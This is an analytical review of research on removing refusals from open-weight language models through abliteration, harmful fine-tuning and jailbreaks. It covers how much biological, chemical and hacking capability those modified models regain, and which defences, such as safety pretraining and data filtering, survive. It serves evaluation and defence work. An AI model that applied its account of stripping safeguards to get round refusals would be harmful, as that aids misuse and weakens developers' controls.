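Even a perfect multiple-choice score wouldn't show that a model can help someone carry out a project. Reflection AI's report on 13 open-weight models, most of them from 2026, has some evidence on the difference. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has 100 questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the human experts' reference score of 31%. A model gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one, so guessing helps far less than it does on WMDP.

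The company then ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, with only a model for help. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. An expert scored the plans, and nobody tried them in a laboratory. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, although both models had scored about 60% on the pathogen test.

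Both models in the trial still had their refusals, and Beam refuses many biological requests. The trial therefore can't distinguish a lack of knowledge from a refusal to answer, which weakens the apparent evidence that multiple-choice accuracy greatly overstates practical help. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, well above everyone else. Reflection AI treats that score as an outlier and concludes that neither model gives novices material help. That seems too confident with ten people in each group, especially since the worry about biological weapons is mostly about the rare person who succeeds.

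Repeating the trial with one group using the original release and the other using its modified version would answer the question far better than multiplying two percentages, but it would be expensive and ethically awkward.

### Requests written by a machine

A language model from DeepSeek wrote the 283 biological and 312 chemical requests. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, then discarded the ones it rated safe. This method produces many requests with little effort, but a model can write requests that sound alarming and make little scientific sense. A compliant answer to such a request raises the compliance rate even though the answer is of no use to anyone.

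Dombrowski and colleagues understandably published no reference answers, so outsiders can't use the requests to check whether the models' answers were correct. Meta's classifier might also favour the kinds of request that Meta trains its own models to refuse. That could partly explain why most of the original Llama models refused nearly everything while the original Qwen models complied with at least 18% of requests, though weaker refusal training at Alibaba would also explain it.

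These doubts apply mainly to the exact rates. Poorly written requests seem unlikely to explain a jump from zero to 98% in one model.

### Newer models

The study's models date from 2024 and come from only two families. The closest follow-up on newer models appears to be *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including Alibaba's Qwen3 series from 2025. For each model and each of nine tampering methods, it searched for the setting that produced the most harmful answers. It accepted a result only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%, to exclude models that complied with everything but had lost their abilities.

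The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and takes account of how specific and convincing an answer is. In each of the 21 models, at least one method pushed the score above 0.74. Among ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Results were similar for two larger models, Qwen3 32B (0.88) and Llama 3 70B (0.93).

This is good evidence that safety training is as easy to remove from the Qwen3 models as it was from Qwen2.5. It isn't quite independent, since several of the researchers work at FAR.AI. The headline scores also cover general harms such as fraud and violence. Hossain and colleagues separately tested the models on FAR.AI's biological, chemical and cyber requests, and increases on those requests correlated at 0.66 with increases in the main score. The two usually rise together, but not closely enough to estimate a missing biology figure from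 the main score.

For the open-weight models of 2026, there are separate measurements of refusal and knowledge in the original releases. Reflection AI ran BioTIER's 398 dangerous prompts on its 13 models. Muse Glimmer, from Meta, refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and GPT-oss 120B 61.3%. The other ten refused 35.9% or less. (SecureBio had measured 47.1% for GPT-oss 120B on the same benchmark. Reflection AI used the model's highest reasoning setting and a different jury, and either could account for some of the difference.)

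For those ten models, removing refusals could raise compliance on BioTIER by at most 36 points, far less than the 98 points measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Most developers of recent open-weight models have left few refusals for an attacker to remove. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison. CAISI tested only resistance to jailbreaks.

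Combining Reflection AI's two sets of figures gives a rough idea of how large a safety gap might be today. Beam scored 61% on the pathogen test and GLM-5.2 scored 60.7%. If removal raised both models' compliance to 98%, which nobody has shown for either, both modified versions would have an effective dangerous capability of about 0.60. Beam's gap would be 0.38, and GLM-5.2's would be at most 0.21. Judged by the gap alone, the more careful developer would look worse, even though the modified versions are equally capable and Beam's original is safer. An evaluator who publishes the gap should therefore also publish the effective dangerous capability of the original and modified versions.

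WMDP is also becoming less useful for this purpose. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, had a biology accuracy of 85%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives 86.3% for GPT-oss 120B and 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, both from 2025. Because compliance after abliteration is also close to 100%, effective dangerous capability is near its maximum, and a much more capable model would get nearly the same score. Chemistry scores have a little more room to rise. Reflection AI read its WMDP chemistry results from answer probabilities, as FAR.AI did, and found accuracies between 58.6% and 78.2%. Reflection AI's harder biology tests separate the models better. On the advanced biology test, for example, Kimi K3 scored 47.9% and Beam 37.9%.

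### Home-made versions and downloaded ones

Researchers who modify a model themselves to remove its refusals know which original they started from and what they did to it. They also test both versions with the same requests and judge, so the modification is the only plausible cause of a large change in the results. An evaluator who downloads a modified version often has to trust the uploader's description, and that version may have had other training too.

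However, FAR.AI tested versions nobody else uses. The versions people download may be more or less compliant, and two models that appear in both studies suggest that they can be less. Sokhansanj's downloaded, abliterated copy of Qwen2.5 32B complied with 82% of his requests, while FAR.AI's own abliterated copy complied with 100% of biological and chemical requests, to the nearest percentage point. For Llama 3.3 70B the figures are 57% and 99%. The comparison is loose, because his requests covered very different subjects and he used a different judge. But FAR.AI's result for Llama 3.3 70B makes it unlikely that size explains why the two largest modified models in his sample, both Llama derivatives, still refused a lot. More probably, the people who made those public versions removed refusals less thoroughly, or his requests tested something other than safety refusals.

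## Worst-case tests by developers and governments

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can compare the model with and without refusals. In worst-case fine-tuning, the developer trains a copy to be as dangerous as possible and then tests it. OpenAI did this with GPT-oss 120B, and its August 2025 study is the fullest published example. On one biology test, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused the questions, while the worst-case copy, which no longer refused, exceeded the human experts' reference score.

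In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) aimed to improve on the usual practice of estimating harm from how often the released model refuses harmful requests.

### An attacker with a million dollars

Wallace's team assumed a skilled attacker with good training infrastructure and the ability to collect specialist data. This attacker could train GPT-oss a good deal further but couldn't build a model as good from scratch. The attacker would have at least a million dollars to spend on computing, whereas abliteration can cost a few dollars.

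OpenAI trained the model further to stop it refusing, which brought its refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero without lowering its scores on general tests. OpenAI also tried to make the model better at biology by training it on specialist material and having it practise searching the web. A separate effort aimed to improve its hacking. Few attackers could match the training system OpenAI used, which was the one behind its own reasoning models. The company kept the resulting weights private and described the method only in outline.

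The team also tested a copy that no longer refused requests but had no extra biology training. This lets readers distinguish the effect of removing refusals from the effect of the extra training.

### A score of zero

OpenAI used four of its own biology tests. The table gives the results for the worst-case version, the copy that does not refuse requests and has had extra biology training. The comparison model, o3, is a closed OpenAI model.

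| Test | Task | Experts' reference score | Result for the worst-case version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts (the original release scored 0.0) |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | 80% | One point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
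| TroubleshootingBench | Work out why an unpublished laboratory procedure failed | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Below the experts and o3 |

The original GPT-oss refused every Gryphon question. The three rival open-weight models in the study (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) also refused some, but the team got past those refusals with jailbreaks and repeated attempts. OpenAI's chart therefore shows a zero for the original GPT-oss next to scores that its rivals got with their refusals bypassed. The worst-case version of GPT-oss scored within the margin of error of all three rivals, although a comparison of only the released models would suggest that GPT-oss knew almost nothing about biological threats.

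Refusals hardly affected the other three tests. Wallace's team describes most of its biology tests as harmless stand-ins without openly malicious questions, although the Tacit Knowledge questions do cover the stages of creating a biological threat. On these three tests, as on WMDP, the original release's scores reflect the model's knowledge fairly well. How much testing the original understates the worst case therefore depends heavily on the questions. An evaluator can avoid understating it by using only questions that models seldom refuse, but must then assume that a model that scores well on them could actually help someone make a weapon.

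According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and giving it a web browser. Anyone can connect an open-weight model to a browser, so people with far less than a million dollars may be able to reproduce much of the worst case. The main reason for doubt is that a cheap edit to remove refusals may damage the model more than OpenAI's careful training did.

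In the hacking tests, by contrast, the original release never refused a task, and the extra training raised its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Most failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which removing refusals couldn't fix. At least in 2025, then, testing the original release gave a good estimate of the worst case for hacking.

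### How dangerous was the worst case?

OpenAI classifies dangerous abilities under an internal policy called the Preparedness Framework. A model counts as "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

For the biology comparison, Wallace's team used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model by using jailbreaks or splitting a harmful question into harmless parts. The worst-case GPT-oss scored one point higher than this version of o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests.

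SecureBio, the organisation behind BioTIER, worked with OpenAI on four more tests, which covered work with dangerous pathogens, basic methods in molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and expertise that only a few specialists have. The virology test originally included images, which GPT-oss can't process, so every model answered a text-only set of 101 questions. Averaged across the four tests, the worst-case GPT-oss performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

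A result near or below o3's offers limited reassurance, because o3 was close to OpenAI's High threshold for biology. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, points out that o3 beat the experts' reference scores on three of the four biology tests OpenAI used at the time. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

The "worst case" is also only the worst that OpenAI managed to produce. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their specialist training data was limited and their tools were simple. An attacker might also gain something by training the model on the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original data. But taking the model's most common answer over many attempts at a question brought no improvement, so some obvious ways to improve its performance don't seem to work.

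### Rival models without the same treatment

OpenAI also had to decide whether GPT-oss would add much to what attackers could already download. The worst-case GPT-oss was generally the most capable of the open-weight models in biology, but its lead was small on most tests. It was level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. Its clearest lead was on TroubleshootingBench, where the original GPT-oss also beat the other models. In the fairest comparison, without web access, at least one other model matched or nearly matched the original on most tests.

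The competing models received neither the extra training nor the same tools, so Wallace's team acknowledges that it underestimated their worst-case risk. A commercial research product that probably combined a DeepSeek model with web search served as a partial substitute, but it had not been trained for biological harm either.

This error makes GPT-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it probably was, which made OpenAI's own decision more cautious, and the team still concluded that the added risk was small. But the comparison is uneven for an evaluator who wants to rank the models, because it sets GPT-oss at its most dangerous against three others that still had most of their safeguards. The ranking could change if all four got the same treatment.

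Even with better data, comparisons with existing models could miss a gradual rise in risk. If each developer shows that its new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, a series of releases could reach the High level without any single release looking like a large step. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

According to the 2025 abstract, the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the abstract listed for the ICLR 2026 conference, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* instead concludes that the "net new harm" from releasing it is limited. That conclusion is relative to the models already available in mid-2025 and doesn't imply that a modified GPT-oss is harmless.

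### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method before it ran the experiments on GPT-oss. They saw an early draft and results from a trial run on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. They made 22 recommendations, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

METR made 17 of these recommendations and published an account of its review in October 2025. OpenAI wanted only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR took no position on whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the account, and OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study. METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

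OpenAI improved the study in several ways. METR was particularly concerned about ProtocolQA because it was the only biology test on which o3 had scored below the experts. An earlier version of the test had overestimated models' abilities, so OpenAI fixed it and retested every model. OpenAI also gave GPT-oss more training in finding errors in laboratory procedures, the skill that ProtocolQA measures, and added TroubleshootingBench, a test based on procedures that models couldn't have seen online.

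METR's most useful recommendation for comparing refusal rates was to separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by a lack of ability. In response, OpenAI published several results for the copy changed only to remove its refusals. Without these results, readers could have compared only the original release and a version with extra biology training, and couldn't have told how much of the difference came from refusals.

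METR was less satisfied with OpenAI's explanation of what counts as High. It had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. So outsiders can see that the worst-case GPT-oss scored near or below o3, but they can't check how close either model came to those thresholds. METR counts five of its six most urgent recommendations as implemented and the sixth, its request for clear criteria, as partly addressed.

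The assumptions about the attacker in OpenAI's study also leave out some plausible cases. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains GPT-oss extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. Somebody else could then start from that more capable version.

OpenAI states that its internal Safety Advisory Group also reviewed the adversarial fine-tuning. It also says that the original release stays below the indicative thresholds for High in all three categories it tracks. An outsider could learn little from that second statement alone, because the original release scored 0.0 on a test where the worst-case version beat the experts.

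### Hadley's call for removal tests

Hadley argued in 2026 that developers should try to remove a leading model's safeguards, and publish the results, before releasing its weights. If the safeguards come off and the model is highly capable, he would consider a controlled release or no release at all. He wrote that he knew of no major open-weight release for which the developer had published such a test.

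The OpenAI study is a counterexample. OpenAI removed refusals from its major release GPT-oss, reported that almost none remained, and measured what the model could then do.

Hadley's claim is fairer if he means a test of how hard the safeguards are to remove. OpenAI didn't report how much time or money it spent removing the refusals, and it didn't try abliteration, the method Hadley had in mind. It used its own training system and assumed that an attacker could do something similar. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether GPT-oss is harder to modify than other models.

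Given TamperBench's results, a developer that attempts removal will probably succeed, so whether it works may be the less important question. The modified model's abilities are much harder to predict, and OpenAI did measure those. Hadley's test would be most informative for the largest new models, where cheap removal may fail or seriously damage the model.

Outside researchers have already done some of this work. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says her team evaluated a few open-weight models and removed their safeguards. She says the removal was trivial and cheap, and that the models' abilities were comparable to those of leading closed models. She does not name the models or give the cost in the interview. Guerra also stresses that getting information from a model is a small step towards an attack, since the attacker would still have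 to obtain materials and build, test and release the biological agent.

The evidence on other developers' 2026 releases mostly supports Hadley. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that Z.ai reported no results from any safeguards tests of the model. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before making its successor, GLM-5.3, open-weight in August. They also report that Moonshot and Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4, before release.

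Reducing an ability could protect against modification better than refusals do, because removing a model's refusals can't restore an ability it has lost. Further training might restore it, though, and the developer would need a worst-case test to find out. Ding and Anderson mention no such test.

The developers may have run tests that they haven't published. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety testing. But outside evaluators can't use unpublished tests, so they still have only the original release to work from.

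### What government evaluators tested

The leading government evaluators of open-weight models are CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain. Their published assessments have mostly measured what the original releases can do, especially in hacking.

For its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers without adding filters, much as a private user might. It didn't test a version with the refusals removed, so it describes its safeguards results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

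GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models tested. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Neither finding is good evidence of how a modified version would behave, since a modified version doesn't need a jailbreak. The biology test didn't measure whether the answers were correct.

To measure the most that American closed models could do, CAISI used versions with their outer safeguards switched off, but it kept the refusals trained into every model. Its comparison of abilities therefore includes versions of the closed models that ordinary users can't get and leaves out a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, which a determined user would probably choose.

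This probably made little difference to the hacking scores, because removing refusals can't raise a model's score much if it already attempts the work. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of ten longer tasks that involved developing ways to exploit software flaws.

AISI had a similar experience when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a hacking task, but complied after the testers retried a few times. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the two models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, a lag that AISI treats as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders may have somewhat less time than that, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

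UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, in the days between its launch as a hosted service and the planned publication of its weights. The tests covered only hacking. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting a simulated attack on a company network. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

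The best time to look for a worst case is before the developer releases the weights, while it can still change its plans. But outsiders can't modify a model they can reach only through a hosted service. The evaluators would have needed the weights, or a developer willing to modify the model for them. Hadley pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could say how Kimi K3 would behave with its safeguards removed.

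CAISI's other reports on Chinese models leave the same gap. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including GPT-oss. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says CAISI ran the weights locally and tried public jailbreaks. CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered the model's hacking, software, science and mathematics abilities. Its May 2026 evaluation found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models across five fields, but reported no results on refusals, with or without modification.

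The 2026 assessments are therefore most detailed on hacking, where the models rarely refused and the original release is a reasonable guide to what a modified version could do. On biology, where OpenAI found that refusals had the largest effect, CAISI's GLM-5.2 report measures how willing the unmodified model is to answer. It includes scores for general science, but none for the knowledge that a modified version could give an attacker.

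## What removal costs a model, and which safeguards survive it

Removing refusals can make a model's answers worse, and a compliance rate near 100% then overstates what a user can get from the modified version. In published measurements, abliteration has lowered most models' scores on knowledge tests only slightly, though it can make a model more likely to accept a popular misconception. Fine-tuning a model to stop it refusing has often made its answers noticeably worse.

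### How large a loss would cancel the gain?

In FAR.AI's tests, abliteration raised Llama 3.3 70B's effective dangerous capability in biology from 0.15 to 0.81. That gain would disappear only if the modified version's accuracy fell from 82% to about 15%, which is worse than random guessing among four options. The losses described below are all much smaller.

Removing refusals adds fewer answers when a model rarely refuses to begin with. As released, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 94.4% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. Even if a modified version answered all of them, it would be less useful if the edit made wrong more than 5.6% of the answers that would otherwise have been correct. The objection is therefore strongest for models that a determined user has little reason to modify.

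That user can also use a modified version only for the questions that better models refuse, so a general loss of ability matters less than it would to someone using it for all their work.

### Fine-tuning costs more than abliteration

In their before-and-after experiments, Dombrowski and colleagues asked every version of each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another language model rate the answers. Models don't refuse trivia, so a lower rating after modification suggests that the modification damaged the model. The table gives ratings out of 100 for six of the eleven models.

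| Model | Original | After abliteration | After fine-tuning on harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80 | 81 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 92 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97 | 98 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97 | Not tested | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 87 | 82 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97 | 97 | 89 |

Abliteration lowered the rating by more than two points in only one model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. With 100 questions, a change of one or two points could easily be chance. Fine-tuning on harmful examples lowered the rating of all eleven models by 5 to 23 points. The largest models generally lost less than the smallest, though the loss didn't shrink steadily with size.

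This damage did not show up in a test of knowledge, the WMDP biology questions. All six models in the table had the same accuracy before and after fine-tuning, to the nearest percentage point. The WMDP score depends only on which answer letter the model gives the highest probability, while the trivia rating is based on the model's written answers. Fine-tuning seems to have made those written answers worse without reducing the models' knowledge.

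The training examples may account for part of this loss. The sample answers that Dombrowski and colleagues print are short, and each ends by asking the user for more details. A model trained on such answers might respond to a trivia question in the same unhelpful way. A more careful attacker could probably avoid some of the loss. Wallace and colleagues preserved GPT-oss's general test scores with only mild adjustments to the training settings.

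Effective dangerous capability does not account for how well a model writes. If answers to dangerous requests lost quality in the same proportion as answers to trivia, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's score would drop from 0.53 to about 0.40. The abliterated version's score would barely change, from 0.73 to 0.72. Leaving out writing quality therefore matters much more for clumsy fine-tuning than for abliteration.

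### What one popular version lost

Publicly shared versions may perform differently from FAR.AI's. In 2026, an independent tester compared one of the most-downloaded abliterated models with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model it was based on. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, fell only from 84.4% to 83.8%. The tester gave no margin of error, so this difference could be noise.

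The loss was larger on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to give a popular but false answer. The score fell from 40.3% to 34.5% when each question had one correct answer, and from 58.3% to 51.4% when several answers could be true. The uploader describes the edit as a crude proof of concept, so a better one might lower scores less. But Arditi and colleagues had also seen TruthfulQA scores drop after abliteration, which suggests crudeness isn't the whole explanation.

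The edit may have made the model more agreeable and so more willing to endorse common beliefs. Or some of the test's topics may be close to those that models learn to refuse, so that suppressing refusal also disturbs the answers. Comparing scores on one model can't show which explanation is right.

### Changes in judgement

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for side effects in decisions unrelated to refusal. He had models play the research director of an investment fund and bet on whether a share would rise or fall over the coming weeks. The bets covered 60 companies on the Warsaw stock exchange over 18 weeks, and each model made every decision five times. He tested an original model and its abliterated version from each of two lines, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and the four models made 21,600 decisions in total. Both versions of each model saw identical briefings,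 and the originals never refused the task, so any difference between the versions had to be a side effect.

The abliterated models were more optimistic, betting on a market rise more often than their originals by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. The difference appeared both when the market rose and when it fell. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. When the models had to criticise their own decisions, both abliterated versions used fewer words expressing doubt. In Qwen, the rate fell from about 3.5 to 1.3 per 100 words.

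The models still followed instructions well, and every answer had the required format. But the abliterated Gemma was less specific about what would change its answer. It gave a concrete price or level in 85% of cases, compared with 95% for the original.

No model showed any skill at predicting the market, so the experiment shows that abliteration changed the models' judgement but not that their judgement became less accurate. Fafuła registered three hypotheses in advance and counts only the one about optimism as confirmed. The same uploader made both abliterated models by a procedure that isn't fully public, and the experiment used only one task, in Polish. It also didn't compare abliteration with a random edit of similar size, so disturbing the weights in some other way might have produced the same shift.

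Fafuła suggests the optimism could be part of a more general positivity or agreeableness. That would fit the lower TruthfulQA scores, but finding out would require a test outside finance.

### Quantization can look like a side effect

Quantization can also lower a model's quality or change its behaviour. In a pilot, Fafuła compared an original model with an abliterated version quantized by a different tool, and abliteration seemed to raise the model's confidence ratings. When he repeated the comparison with unquantized models, the abliterated Gemma gave slightly lower ratings than its original.

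The pilot's decisions were also unstable, with 45% changing direction across five repeats, compared with 5% to 9% in the clean experiment. Fafuła attributes much of that instability to quantization and a more complicated prompt.

He found another error in the main experiment. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template, the file that arranges instructions and messages into the form a model expects. The template garbled the instructions, so he discarded that model's results and reran it with the original Gemma's template.

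Someone who runs a quantized modified version at home gets the effects of both quantization and refusal removal. Quantizing the original model also lowers its quality somewhat, so a comparison shows how much removing refusals degrades the model only if both versions have the same precision and receive the same input.

### Which losses matter for a biological or chemical request

A loss of scientific knowledge would matter most directly, but abliteration barely changed the accuracy of FAR.AI's models on biology and chemistry.

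A person attempting a complicated project also needs help with reasoning, such as working out why something failed. Neither MMLU nor a trivia quiz measures this well. OpenAI's tests of laboratory troubleshooting are more relevant, but they didn't cover edits that need little compute, such as abliteration.

A model's poorer judgement could seriously handicap a novice, who may waste weeks following a confident mistake that an expert might notice. But a model that expresses less doubt might also encourage someone to continue, which Hadley counts as help. The loss of cautious language could therefore make a modified version more or less dangerous, depending on whether its answers are right.

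A vague answer can still count as compliance, so a fine-tuned model that answers everything in a few vague sentences could get a high compliance rate and still be of little use.

### Building safety into the main training run

Refusals that a developer adds at the end of training are easy to remove. Safety pretraining instead shapes the text a model learns from during its main training run. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested whether its effects survive abliteration. They gave 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts to six versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2, which differed in their training data, before and after abliteration. GPT-5 judged whether each response was a refusal.

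| Training data | Refusal of harmful prompts after abliteration |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Fell |
| Only text that a classifier rated safe | Fell |
| Safe text, plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones | Fell for many prompts, from the highest starting level |
| The same, plus tags marking harmful material | Stayed high, with a small change |
| Safe and rewritten text, plus examples of refusals | Fell less than without the examples |
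| All of these together | Stayed high, with the smallest change |

The standard SmolLM2, which had no safety pretraining, lost many of its refusals. So did GLM-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, two ordinary open-weight models included for comparison. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low throughout, so the versions that kept refusing harmful ones weren't refusing everything.

Agnihotri and colleagues think combining several kinds of safety data spreads the signals for refusal through the model, so that suppressing one direction no longer removes them. That is plausible, but they measured only refusals, not how the signals were distributed. The sample is also so small that a different response to one harmful prompt changes a refusal rate by two percentage points, and they report no margins of error.

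A bigger doubt comes from another comparison model, Qwen3 14B, which lost no refusals although it had no special safety pretraining. Yet Hossain and colleagues got every Qwen3 model they tested to answer harmful requests, and the abliterated Qwen3 in Fafuła's study refused at most one of six sensitive prompts. Qwen3 14B probably kept its refusals because the edit was weak. Agnihotri and colleagues used a simple form of abliteration that changes the model's internal calculations while it runs, without changing its stored weights. A stronger edit might also defeat the full combination of safety data.

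*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that refusal rates after removal varied widely between models and weren't consistently higher in newer ones.

A model that resists abliteration won't necessarily resist fine-tuning. In a side experiment, *Deep Ignorance* compared two models from the same safety pretraining project, one of them trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered model withstood fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one. It was also much easier to get harmful answers from the filtered model by including examples of such answers in the prompt.

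### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* proposes that filtering training data can't reliably prevent a general tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, because a model needs no particular fact to behave that way. Filtering is more suited to detailed scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents and which removing refusals can't reveal if the model never learned it.

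To test this for biology, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which a filter had removed documents containing several terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed between 8% and 9% of the documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, even with the most demanding method.

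| Test | Unfiltered model | Model with the strictest filter | Pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| WMDP biology, with each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | Varies |

The multiple-choice test leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The second test doesn't let the model compare the options, so it is harder to guess by elimination. The filtered model did no better than chance on the second test, and its general abilities barely changed.

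The researchers then tried to teach the missing material back to the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology papers, each step being one update to the weights from a small batch of text. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with other defences. According to *Deep Ignorance*, attackers could undo earlier defences against fine-tuning within several hundred steps, often far fewer. Fine-tuning on harmless data, which quickly defeated one of the other defences, didn't restore the filtered models' knowledge.

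The attack's ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which isn't an enormous obstacle. Finding good material may be harder. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and the researchers think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and involve experts. That is far more than abliteration costs, but one capable person could do the work and publish the result for everyone else.

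Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. The filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

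The researchers say that a user who can already find the right passage may not need much help from a model. That seems too reassuring for models that can search for, select and combine many sources. Web browsing accounted for part of the improvement in OpenAI's worst-case biology tests, so a modified version of a filtered model could probably recover some of its missing knowledge by searching the web.

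The models were also weak by current standards. The unfiltered one answered 53% of the full set of WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 73% for Llama 3.1 8B. A larger model might infer some of the filtered-out facts from ordinary biology. The models weren't trained as chat assistants, so the study didn't test what happens when a developer combines filtering with refusals and someone then removes the refusals.

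### OpenAI's smaller cut

OpenAI tried a milder approach with GPT-oss, reducing several biology datasets in the model's main training run by about half. The result was less encouraging. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. After the same training to remove refusals, the two performed about equally well on biology.

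Halving the data therefore seems to have made little difference. Wallace and colleagues find this partly reassuring, because it implies that an attacker may not gain much quickly by training GPT-oss on more biology. But it also means that the reduction wasn't much of a safeguard.

OpenAI's result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. If a fact appears in many documents, removing half of them may still leave plenty to learn from, while the stricter filters in *Deep Ignorance* were meant to remove nearly all the relevant material. OpenAI also compared two different models, so other differences in their training could have hidden an effect. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had the same design and the same amount of training, so it is better evidence on whether filtering can work. OpenAI's result suggests that a developer's claim to have reduced dangerous training data may mean very little without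 a test.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of GPT-oss's training data, in addition to halving the biology datasets. The comparison of GPT-oss with o4-mini doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

### Equal refusal rates can hide different models

As released, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 405B each complied with 3% of FAR.AI's biological requests, so they would score equally in a refusal comparison. After Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same harmful examples, the smaller model had an effective dangerous capability of 0.47 and the larger one 0.68. The larger model also wrote better answers, with a trivia rating of 92 compared with 74 for the smaller one.

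Models of the same size can also differ in what they can provide once their refusals are removed. Suppose a developer trained the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* to refuse 95% of biological requests. They would score the same in a refusal comparison. If somebody then removed the refusals from both, the unfiltered model could supply whatever biology it had learned, while the filtered one would often guess unless the user gave it the relevant text.

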